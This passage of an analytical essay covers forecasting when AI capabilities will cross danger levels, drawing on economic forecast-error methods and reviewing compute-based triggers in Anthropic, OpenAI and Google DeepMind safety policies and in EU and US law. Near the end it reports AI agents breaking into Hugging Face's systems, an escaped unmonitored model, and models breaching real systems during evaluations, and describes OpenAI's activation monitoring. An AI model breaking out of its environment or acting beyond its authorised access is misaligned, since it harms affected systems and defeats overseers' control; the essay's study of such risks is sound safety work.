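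A 16-quarter window is twice as long as the invented developer's whole plan. With four quarterly tests of the horizon, each typically off by a third of a doubling, the average has a standard error of a sixth of a doubling. The developer would notice a bias of half a doubling, equivalent to three months, but could easily miss a bias of a quarter of a doubling. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all four tests share, such as one caused by a batch of tasks that is too easy.

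Forecasters can also revise too gradually. Abiry and colleagues found that the Bank's last revision to an unemployment forecast could be predicted from its earlier revisions, which suggests that its forecasters were slow to take in news. If each update of the developer's forecast brings the crossing forward by a month, the next one will probably do the same, so the developer should immediately move the trigger by more than a month instead of moving it one month after each update.

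Some bias is deliberate. Coroneo notes that a policymaker's best forecast depends on which errors they most want to avoid. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024) add in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* that the Bank's committee may sometimes have used its forecast to steer market expectations of interest rates. A developer's forecasters might similarly choose early dates to be safe. If managers then apply the cost-ratio rule to those dates, they count the same caution twice. If an evaluator later removes the bias without knowing its purpose, they remove the caution too. A cleaner approach is to keep the forecast central and put all the caution into the trigger.

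### Correcting after one or two errors

Getting a reliable average of past errors can take years. A faster method is to add the latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. Forecasters have done this for decades, and critics used to call such changes "con adjustments" because they thought a good model shouldn't need them. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) use these corrections to find out what has gone wrong in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*.

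After the first large error, the forecaster treats the observation as a one-off and keeps the old trend. If it was a one-off, the next forecast will be about right. If the trend has changed, the next forecast will miss in the same direction, because the old and new trends keep moving apart. After a second error, the forecaster tests whether a jump or a new trend better explains both errors, and uses the better explanation for the next forecast.

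Castle and colleagues tried the method on British consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, and an earlier version of their work, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (2025), gives a month-by-month account. The model underpredicted prices in April and May 2021, and a new trend fitted to those two months gave accurate forecasts until September. Prices then accelerated again, and the model needed a second correction after errors in October and November. A third followed in spring 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Forecasts then stayed close to actual prices for more than a year, through the peak of inflation and much of its fall. By October 2023 prices were rising more slowly than predicted, so the model needed a fourth correction.

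In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), the same economists conclude that slow reactions and unpredictable shocks both contributed to the Bank's errors. That may be right, but they ran the exercise after seeing the whole episode, and they dated the start of the second new trend by looking at a graph. Even with this hindsight, the forecasts failed just after each change. According to INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, they propose the method as an addition to the Bank's models, not a replacement.

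The method works fastest when the change in trend is large compared with the noise. In simulations with 80 observations before the change, Castle and colleagues detected it more than 90% of the time after one new observation if growth per period had changed by at least four times the noise. After two observations, a change of twice the noise was enough. For the invented developer, the change is smaller than the noise. A shift from 4 to 6 doublings of effective compute a year raises the growth of the horizon from 0.5 to 0.75 doublings a quarter, while the tests are typically off by a third of a doubling. The gap between the horizon and its old trend would take a year to reach three times the test error, and by then the safeguard would be late.

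A developer that corrects sooner may be reacting to noise. If the errors are independent and unbiased, adding the whole of the last error to the next forecast makes the typical error 41% larger, because each error then includes the noise from two tests. Two errors in a row have the same sign half the time by chance, and four in a row do so one time in eight. Castle and colleagues therefore look for errors that are large and growing as well as one-sided, and warn that a correction based on a single error can make forecasts worse if that error came from an outlier or a jump.

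A partial correction reduces this risk. If the forecaster thinks a typical bias would be about as large as the noise in one test, the best weight on the average of the last *n* errors is

*n* / (*n* + 1).

She should correct for half of one error, two thirds of the average of two, and four fifths of the average of four.

### Revising the response coefficient

By month 6, the developer's horizon had gained 2 doublings while effective compute gained 3, which implies a response coefficient of 0.67 instead of the assumed 0.5. Suppose that the developer's original estimate had a standard deviation of 0.1. The new figure is about as uncertain, because a test error of a third of a doubling, spread over 3 doublings of compute, comes to roughly 0.1. With equal uncertainty on both, the developer should give them equal weight:

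(0.5 + 0.67) / 2 ≈ 0.58.

Raising the horizon from 10 hours to 160 takes 4 doublings, so the critical input level falls from 4 / 0.5 = 8 input doublings to 4 / 0.58, or about 6.9. The revised model gives a horizon of 34 hours in month 6. The measured horizon was 40 hours, and the developer attributes the remaining gap to noise.

The next table shows how different interpretations of the same error change the latest safe start. In each case, the trigger level is the critical level minus the growth expected during the 9-month lead time.

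| Explanation of the error | Critical level, in doublings | Latest safe start after a level shift | Latest safe start after a growth shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise (coefficient 0.5) | 8 | month 12 | month 7 |
| Bias of half a doubling | 7 | month 9 | month 5 |
| Partly the coefficient (0.58) | 6.9 | month 8.6 | month 4.7 |
| Entirely the coefficient (0.67) | 6 | month 6 | month 3 |

With the revised coefficient, the trigger level after a growth shift is 6.9 − 4.5 = 2.4 doublings. The developer is already at 3, so it has passed the trigger and should start at once. If compute jumped only once, the trigger level is 6.9 − 3 = 3.9 doublings, which the developer will reach in about month 8.6.

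Even that date may be too late. Combining two equally uncertain estimates lowers the standard deviation to 0.07, which leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the true coefficient is above 0.67. In that case, the latest safe start after a level shift is month 6. By the cost-ratio rule, the developer should start now whichever shift has occurred, even though it hasn't rejected its old model.

The bias and the revised coefficient give similar dates here but would lead to different forecasts later. A bias of half a doubling stays the same as compute grows. If the coefficient is 0.67 and the developer keeps using 0.5, its forecasts will be 1.3 doublings too low once compute has grown by 8 doublings. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from one reading, because it shows the error at only one level of compute.

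### Finding a wrong coefficient in past forecasts

To separate the two, a forecaster needs errors from cases in which the input grew by different amounts. *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (Blanchard and Leigh, 2013) uses such errors from the economic forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in spring 2010. Many European governments were about to cut spending or raise taxes, and economists disagreed about how much this would reduce growth. The paper compares the error in each of 26 economies' growth forecasts for 2010–11 with the size of the budget tightening that the IMF had expected there.

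Each additional percentage point of GDP in planned fiscal tightening went with growth about 1.1 points lower than the IMF had forecast. Forecasters already knew the plans when they made the forecasts, so if they had judged the effect of tightening correctly, their errors should have been unrelated to the amount planned. The natural explanation is that tightening reduced growth more than they had assumed.

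A test for bias would have revealed very little, because growth was on average 0.2 points higher than forecast across the 26 economies. The IMF had been too pessimistic about countries that planned little tightening and too optimistic about those that planned a lot, and the errors largely cancelled out.

Critics questioned whether a few countries had produced the result. CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, notes that the OECD thought it depended on including Greece. When Blanchard and Leigh removed Greece and Germany, the countries with the largest policy changes, the estimated effect fell from 1.1 points to 0.8 but remained statistically significant. Methods that give less weight to outliers produced similar estimates, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

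The effect also changed over time. It was typically between 0.3 and 0.5 points for forecasts covering 2011–12 and 2012–13, and there was no sign of it in 1997–2008. Budget cuts may have done less damage later in the crisis, or forecasters may have learned from their errors. Either way, a forecaster who applied the 2010 correction to a 2012 forecast would have overcorrected.

Kanngiesser and Willems applied the method to the Bank of England's forecasts since 2011. Its inflation forecasts showed no bias, but inflation tended to exceed them when the Bank had forecast strong real wage growth, which suggests that the Bank underestimated how much wages affect prices. They argue that the method works for conditional forecasts because forecasters choose their response coefficients independently of the paths they later assume. A wrong path can therefore cause a forecast error without changing the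 coefficients.

Blanchard and Leigh had data on many countries over only one short period, which makes their method attractive for AI. A forecaster could predict the time horizons of several developers from their planned compute, then check whether those that planned the fastest growth beat her forecasts by the most. An algorithmic advance that helped every developer equally would bias all the forecasts without changing the coefficient on planned compute growth. But the developers with the largest compute plans may also have the best researchers, and she would then attribute to compute some gains that came from the researchers. Blanchard and Leigh faced a similar problem because heavily indebted countries might have grown slowly anyway, but with 26 economies they could control for debt and other conditions. There are far fewer frontier developers, and not many of them publish their compute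 plans.

### When errors are larger than expected

A forecaster can also underestimate her uncertainty. Suppose the errors in eight of the invented developer's past forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 months instead of the assumed 4. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 4 to 12 months. The developer can't be sure its assumption was wrong, but the interval extends much further above 6 than below it, so keeping the margin at 4 would be optimistic.

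Forecast errors can widen because the economy has become more volatile, as the Bank of England thinks it did after 2020, even if the model is not at fault. That volatility can pass. Abiry and colleagues show that the errors in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts were far outside the usual range for 2022 but back within it for 2024. A developer that widens its margin after a bad year should therefore decide in advance when to reconsider it.

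Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an automatic rule for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Conformal inference builds a forecast interval from the sizes of past errors. For a 90% interval, it takes a width that would have covered about 90% of them. The adaptive version then changes the target after every result. Let *q* be the chance of a miss that the forecaster currently aims for. She starts at 10% and updates it by

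new *q* = old *q* + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The constant γ sets the speed of adjustment. After a miss *q* falls, so the next interval is wider. After a success *q* rises slightly, and the interval narrows.

The developer mainly worries that the horizon will be longer than forecast, so it could apply the rule to the upper limit alone. With γ at 0.05, one miss lowers *q* from 10% to 5.5%, and nine successes are needed to restore it. If the developer used *q* as the cut-off in the cost-ratio rule, with the original mean and standard deviation, one miss would move the start from month 10 to about month 8.6. A second miss in a row would lower *q* to 1% and move the start to about month 5.7. After a third, *q* would be negative, which under the rule means an interval with no upper limit. With no useful forecast left,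 the developer should begin work at once.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target whatever process generates the data, even if the model is wrong and its errors keep changing. But with γ at 0.05, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the target only after 380 results, or 95 years of quarterly tests. Gibbs and Candès demonstrated their method on daily stock prices, which provide thousands of results. The developer also has too few past errors to build the intervals. It needs at least 9 for a 10% upper limit and 99 for a 1% limit, unless it assumes a particular distribution, as the dates above do.

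The rule also treats all misses alike, so a horizon just above the upper limit has the same effect on *q* as one four times as long. If the forecasts are biased, the rule keeps widening the interval when the forecaster should be moving its centre. It is most useful as a fallback for errors she can't yet explain.

### How strongly to act when the model is in doubt

Economists disagree about whether a policymaker who doubts a model should act less strongly on it, or more. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed in the 1950s that in some cases doubt makes no difference. Under their result, called certainty equivalence, the best policy is the one that would be right if the central forecast were certain. It holds when outcomes depend linearly on the policy, losses grow with the square of the miss in either direction, and the uncertainty adds to the outcome without changing the effect of the policy.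 The counterpart for a trigger is to start in month 15 whether the standard deviation is 4 months or 6, which makes sense if early and late starts are equally harmful. The invented developer loses nine times as much from one error as from the other, so its best date depends heavily on the spread.

William Brainard showed in 1967 that the result also fails when the policymaker is unsure how strongly the policy works. Suppose that the developer wants to lower its horizon in month 24 by *D* doublings and can do so by cutting effective compute by *x* doublings. Each doubling cut lowers the horizon by *b* doublings on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. With squared losses, the best cut is

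*x* = *b* × *D* / (*b*² + *s*²).

If *b* is 0.5 and *s* is zero, lowering the horizon by one doubling requires a cut of 2 doublings. If *s* is 0.25, the best cut is 1.6 doublings, because a bigger cut brings the expected horizon closer to the goal but makes the result less predictable, and near the goal the added unpredictability outweighs the gain. The formula doesn't include ordinary noise in the horizon.

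Brainard's argument for a smaller response is strongest when the policymaker is unsure how much effect an action will have, when doing too much is about as bad as doing too little, and when the policymaker can act again after seeing the result. A central bank that changes its interest rate in small steps is often in that position. The argument doesn't apply to every uncertain coefficient. Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank unsure how long inflation will persist may need to respond more strongly, because inflation could last if the bank leaves it alone. Brainard also pointed out that the case for a smaller response can reverse if the policy tends to work best when other shocks are at their worst.

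Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics, treats the policymaker's main model as an approximation. The policymaker also considers other models close enough to the main one that the data can't easily rule them out. For each policy, she finds the model under which it would do the most damage, and she chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. In several studies of monetary policy, this led to stronger responses than the main model alone would justify, often because inflation persisted in the worst case. Gadi Barlevy cautioned in a 2011 review that planning for the worst case can also favour a weaker response.

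A simplified version shows how it would change the developer's start date. Suppose that the developer is willing to say only that the latest safe start lies between months *L* and *U*. If it starts in month *s*, the worst possible loss from being early is *a* × (*U* − *s*), and the worst from being late is 9*a* × (*s* − *L*). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*s* = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / 10.

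If the range extends two standard deviations on either side of month 15, the start would be about month 8.6 with a standard deviation of 4 months and month 5.4 with one of 6 months. Both dates are more than a month earlier than those from the cost-ratio rule. The weakness is that the start depends entirely on the ends of the range. Making the early end a month earlier makes the start 0.9 months earlier, however unlikely that extra month is, so anyone who can imagine a worse case can change the decision.

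The effect of worst-case planning on a cut in compute depends on how bad it is to miss in each direction. Suppose that cutting compute by one doubling lowers the horizon by between 0.25 and 0.75 doublings, and the aim is still to lower it by one. If missing in either direction is equally bad, the worst-case rule gives a cut of 2 doublings, the same as if the effect were known to be 0.5. If a horizon that is too long is nine times as bad as one that is too short by the same amount, the cut rises to 3.3 doublings.

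Brainard's caution applies only weakly to the safeguard, because starting the work early doesn't make the models' capabilities any less predictable. The developer can stop a project it turns out not to need, but it can't recover lost lead time. These conditions favour acting before the evidence is settled, especially if the developer has some reason to believe the worst cases. The case for a small first step is stronger for slowing the growth of compute. The developer doesn't know how much the slowdown will affect the horizon, it may lose a great deal by cutting too far, and it can cut again after the next test. That reasoning fails if the models could pass the danger level before the next test, because the developer may then have no chance to correct a cut that was too small.

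## Company triggers tied to effective compute

The invented developer uses effective compute to decide when to start building a safeguard. In their first safety policies, real AI companies used it to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the test results determined whether they could keep training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote such rules between September 2023 and May 2024. By March 2025, twelve companies had published some kind of safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

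### The first versions

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from Anthropic (2023), grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to need safeguards that weren't ready. It would test for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the dangerous level, leaving a safety buffer meant to equal sixfold growth in effective compute.

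In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run tests as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework set no numerical buffer and no time limit for improvements after pre-training, although it required a dedicated team to report on risks every month.

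In its May 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it was aiming to test "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". According to a footnote, the company would leave a buffer of the same size by choosing tests it was confident would give a warning before a model came within sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level.

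| First version | Compute interval | Time limit | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | 6-fold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2-fold | none fixed | none stated |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6-fold or 3 months |

OpenAI went furthest in letting forecasts trigger safeguards, noting that many safeguards need lead time. If it forecast that a model would reach "high" risk in some category, it had to have stronger security in place by the time the model reached that level. In one of its examples, staff project, because of a new prompting technique, that a model will have critical hacking ability within six months, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has sufficient safeguards. Anthropic also made a forecast before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board.

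### What happens when growth speeds up

Fourfold growth is 2 doublings, which take 6 months at the invented developer's original pace of 4 doublings a year. If growth shifts to 6 doublings a year, they take 4 months, so the tests come more often without anyone having to notice the shift or revise the rule. With a response coefficient of 0.5, the horizon doubles between tests at either pace, so no test has to cover more new capability than the last. This is the advantage of testing at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve, as Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* statement described it.

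The fourfold rule matters most during a large training run. Suppose a developer spends four months training a model with 16 times the compute of its predecessor, using the same algorithms. The new model passes its predecessor's compute after about a week and reaches 4 times that amount after one month and 16 times at the end, so the rule requires tests after the first month and at the end. Anthropic warned that a partly trained model can be hard to test, because it hasn't had its final fine-tuning and its performance may not rise smoothly with compute.

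Unlike the interval, the buffer doesn't adjust to faster growth. With a coefficient of 0.5, a sixfold compute buffer below the 160-hour danger level puts the warning at about 65 hours. If the developer tests a model just before it reaches 65 hours, the warning comes only after a fourfold increase in compute, when most of the buffer is gone.

| | 4 doublings a year | 6 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
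| The sixfold buffer lasts | 7.8 months | 5.2 months |
| The fourfold interval lasts | 6 months | 4 months |
| Time left after the latest possible warning | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |

Google DeepMind's buffer was no larger than the compute interval between its tests, so under the compute rule alone, a warning could come just as a model reached the dangerous level. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the buffer as a way to keep models from reaching that level between tests. The buffer can do that, but it doesn't guarantee time to respond. In practice, the tests scheduled every three months would often have given an earlier warning.

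None of these margins is close to the nine months that the developer needs for its safeguard. To build it without interrupting training, the developer would need a buffer that covers both the test interval and the growth during the lead time:

2 + 4 × 0.75 = 5 doublings, or 32-fold.

At 6 doublings a year, it would need 6.5 doublings, or about 91-fold.

Anthropic could manage with a much smaller buffer because it had promised to pause. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too conservative. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would not resume until those safeguards were in place, so the buffer only had to last long enough for testing. A late warning would delay Anthropic's training and cost it money, and the policy committed it to planning its finances for a possible pause.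 A pause could also put a developer far behind its rivals. If the invented developer paused for nine months while a rival kept growing at 4 doublings a year, the rival's effective compute would grow eightfold.

### Progress that the compute measure misses

A model can become more capable after pre-training if engineers fine-tune it, write better prompts or give it new tools. Anthropic included fine-tuning techniques in its definition of effective compute, but suggested measuring it with something like the model's accuracy at predicting a set of text. That measure would miss much of the improvement in how well a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, which the three-month limit was meant to catch.

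For the invented developer, three months is also half the time that a fourfold increase takes. Between large training runs, the time limit would therefore determine when it tests, unless effective compute grew by more than 8 doublings a year. The time limit also reduces the harm from a bad estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If the developer underestimated that efficiency and put its growth in effective compute at 3.5 doublings a year, it would think that a fourfold increase takes almost seven months, but it would still have to test after three.

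In October 2024 Anthropic extended the limit to six months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that testing every three months had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. This trade-off is real, because a frequent test is of little use if it misses a capability. But at 4 doublings a year, the invented developer's effective compute would grow up to fourfold between tests under the six-month limit, instead of twofold. If post-training also lengthened the horizon by one doubling a year, the post-training gain that could go untested would rise from 19% to 41%.

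The longer limit made the compute rule more important. At 6 doublings a year, effective compute grows fourfold in four months. The old three-month limit would have required a test before then, but under the new limit the fourfold increase triggers the test.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve its models' results. It said that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The invented example supports this. If the response coefficient is two thirds instead of 0.5, it takes only 3.8 times as much effective compute to get from 65 hours to 160. That is less than the fourfold interval between tests, so a model could pass the danger level before the next test. But when late warnings are much more harmful than early ones,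 uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to make it larger.

### Making the company show that a model is safe

Anthropic still had a margin after dropping the buffer, because the change altered what its staff had to prove. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) counted a model as "notably more capable" after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic then had to make a case that the model was unlikely to reach any dangerous threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. If it couldn't, it had to treat the threshold as crossed and upgrade its safeguards.

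This rule handles some kinds of forecast error better than a fixed buffer. If tests become less reliable or progress becomes harder to predict, the company will find it harder to rule out danger and should strengthen its safeguards sooner. Anthropic acknowledged that it might adopt stronger safeguards even if a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. But the rule leaves more to judgment than a fixed multiple does, because the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case for ruling out danger was good enough.

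Version 2.2 still used input growth to limit risk between tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict the next increase in effective compute to less than fourfold until stronger safeguards were ready. For the invented developer at 4 doublings a year, a twofold limit would mean testing again after three months instead of six. The policy also set a checkpoint based on measured capability, which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its next security standard by the time its models reached this checkpoint. It would then begin testing for more advanced research ability.

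Anthropic called effective compute, its measure of input, a fairly new concept that it might replace. It measured post-training improvements in calendar months because it had no better metric.

### Reports in place of compute intervals

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July no longer schedules tests by compute. Instead, every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report that covers what its models can do, what safeguards it has, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can test as often as it likes between reports.

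A report due every six months is a date trigger, so it doesn't come sooner when the input grows faster. Between two reports, the invented developer's effective compute would grow fourfold on the original path and eightfold after the growth shift. Each report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so a model that goes into use just after that date could go seven months before a regular report covers it.

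Anthropic tries to close this gap with extra reports. It must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules could respond faster to drift than a fourfold compute interval, because a sudden gain in capability can trigger a report even if compute hasn't changed. But they apply only when Anthropic decides that a difference is significant, and the policy has no numerical threshold for this.

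Capability thresholds now determine which safeguards Anthropic plans to have. Using them doesn't require converting compute into capability, so an error in the response coefficient doesn't shift them. Anthropic still needs a forecast, because safeguards take time to prepare. To address this, it has a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for better safeguards. If the company meets those goals early enough, it won't need an accurate forecast of when models will reach each threshold. The goals are not binding, although Anthropic says it will openly report whether it meets them.

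Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The second condition requires about twice the rate of progress seen without significant help from AI. A footnote illustrates this with effective compute. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean about 81-fold growth a year.

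For the invented developer, doubling the rate would mean going from 4 doublings a year to 8. The shift to 6 would not reach the threshold, even though a safeguard scheduled for month 15 would then be eight months late. The threshold is meant to detect AI systems that are rapidly speeding up their own development, so a company can't rely on it to detect ordinary drift.

It can also miss an acceleration that something else offsets. Suppose AI research assistants would raise the developer's growth to 8 doublings a year, but a chip shortage holds it at 4. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the offsetting forces might continue and keep growth steady. That forecast is defensible, but if the shortage ended suddenly, the developer would have little warning of the faster growth.

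The threshold is also difficult to measure. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9 times, is very close to it, and other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results above and below it. METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's, so the estimate doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed, but it does show that the answer could depend on the choice of index.

### Why the promise to pause changed

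Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 rewrite was competition. It argued that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued with weaker ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain cases. One is when it clearly leads in developing highly capable AI and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Another is when all relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. In other cases, it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

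The argument is plausible if a pause by one company hardly slows the others, but weaker if other companies or governments would follow its example. Either way, the change makes lead time more important. A company with an unfinished safeguard would have had to stop under the first policy but may decide to continue under the new one, so a late forecast can leave a dangerous capability without adequate protection.

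OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the framework's second version, says the company may also adjust some of its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

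A forecaster who uses these policies now has to predict both how fast the input will grow and what competitors will do. The hypothetical developer could reach its trigger on schedule and still act differently because a rival had released a less protected model the month before.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind since their first versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three categories of capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company combines automated tests with more detailed reviews. Automated tests are easy to repeat, which should help when models change quickly. The article also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If so, more frequent testing may have made the reviews less thorough, the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for testing less often.

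Critics of OpenAI's framework worry about what it covers and how the company will apply it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to leaving persuasion to society at large and argues that a company has to track risks long before they become problems. Testing more often gives no warning of a capability that the company doesn't test for. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, about the first version, warns that a company might treat its requirements as boxes to tick and might fail to anticipate a sudden jump in capability when it matters most. Tests at every doubling of compute reduce the risk of missing a jump but can't rule it out, because a new technique can improve a model between tests.

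In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the risks of training and testing models inside the company had grown. OpenAI briefly paused some training and held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. This resembles Anthropic's option of restricting the next increase in compute when a model is near a threshold, although OpenAI didn't publish a compute multiple.

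The new controls include continuous monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. The trigger is a comparison with an existing model, so OpenAI can apply it without forecasting effective compute, but someone still has to judge how capable an unfinished model is.

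Monitoring can reveal a break-in within minutes, far sooner than a quarterly test would. But it can't replace a forecast, because it detects only what a model is doing now. It also has to cover the right activity. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't monitored every training run and use of models with tools, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the escaped model was never monitored.

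A trigger that starts a test can come too late if the test isn't yet safe to run. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. A developer therefore has to allow time to secure its test environment before the test is due, as well as lead time for any safeguard the results might require.

Google DeepMind has continued to organise its framework around dangerous capability levels. The February 2025 version requires tests of how close models are to those levels, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that each level has a plan for reducing the risk and a recommended level of security. In 2024, the company said it also intended to forecast when models would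 reach each level, which would address the lack of lead time in its original buffer.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could never measure a company's effective compute directly, but they could use Anthropic's old numbers to catch a clear violation. Growth in training compute is a lower bound on growth in effective compute, as long as algorithms aren't getting worse. If an outside estimate put a new model's training compute at 20 times its predecessor's, and that ratio was three times too high, the true increase would still be almost sevenfold, and the company should have run at least one test before training ended. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked more precisely.

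Under Anthropic's newer policy, readers can most easily check whether a Risk Report appears on time. This is simpler than estimating effective compute, and the report gives far more information than a date in a testing log. Anthropic must also disclose each redaction and try to explain it briefly. But readers can't tell how much effective compute has grown since the last report, and they have no published multiple for judging whether Anthropic should have issued an extra one.

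External reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions and publish their own assessment of its evidence and reasoning. Anthropic must arrange such a review if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge the risk properly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review, though that one may stay private. Reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, which outsiders would need to estimate its compute.

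Anthropic could restore part of the old check by publishing how much effective compute has grown since the last report, without giving the total. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but they could compare the reported growth with estimates of training compute and with changes in the models' test results.

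## Legal triggers tied to training compute

A company can tie a trigger to effective compute because it can study its own algorithms. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute alone, which an inspector or a cloud provider can check without seeing the algorithms. A statutory compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a model's developer has extra legal duties. The threshold selects models for closer scrutiny and isn't meant to mark the exact point where a model becomes dangerous. It rests on an implicit forecast that capability and risk rise with training compute. That forecast has no date and no stated input path, so nobody can tell from the threshold alone when the forecast is out of date.

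### The thresholds and who can change them

| Law | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | in force, number unchanged |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | in force |
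| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with the same revenue test | takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has been met. The Act's recitals note that developers allocate compute well before training, so they should know in advance that they will exceed the threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

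The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions changing the number or adding thresholds. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, for example if it has a very large number of users.

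The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

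The US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher. It required developers to report training runs above the threshold to the government, along with their security measures and safety test results. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold regularly. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

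California adopted the 10^26 threshold in 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and it covers developers from the start of a training run if they intend to pass the threshold. These developers must all publish a report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents. Those above the revenue limit must also publish a safety framework and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

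Under California's law, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department took public comments until June 2026. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August. The department can only advise, so the compute threshold stays the same until the legislature acts.

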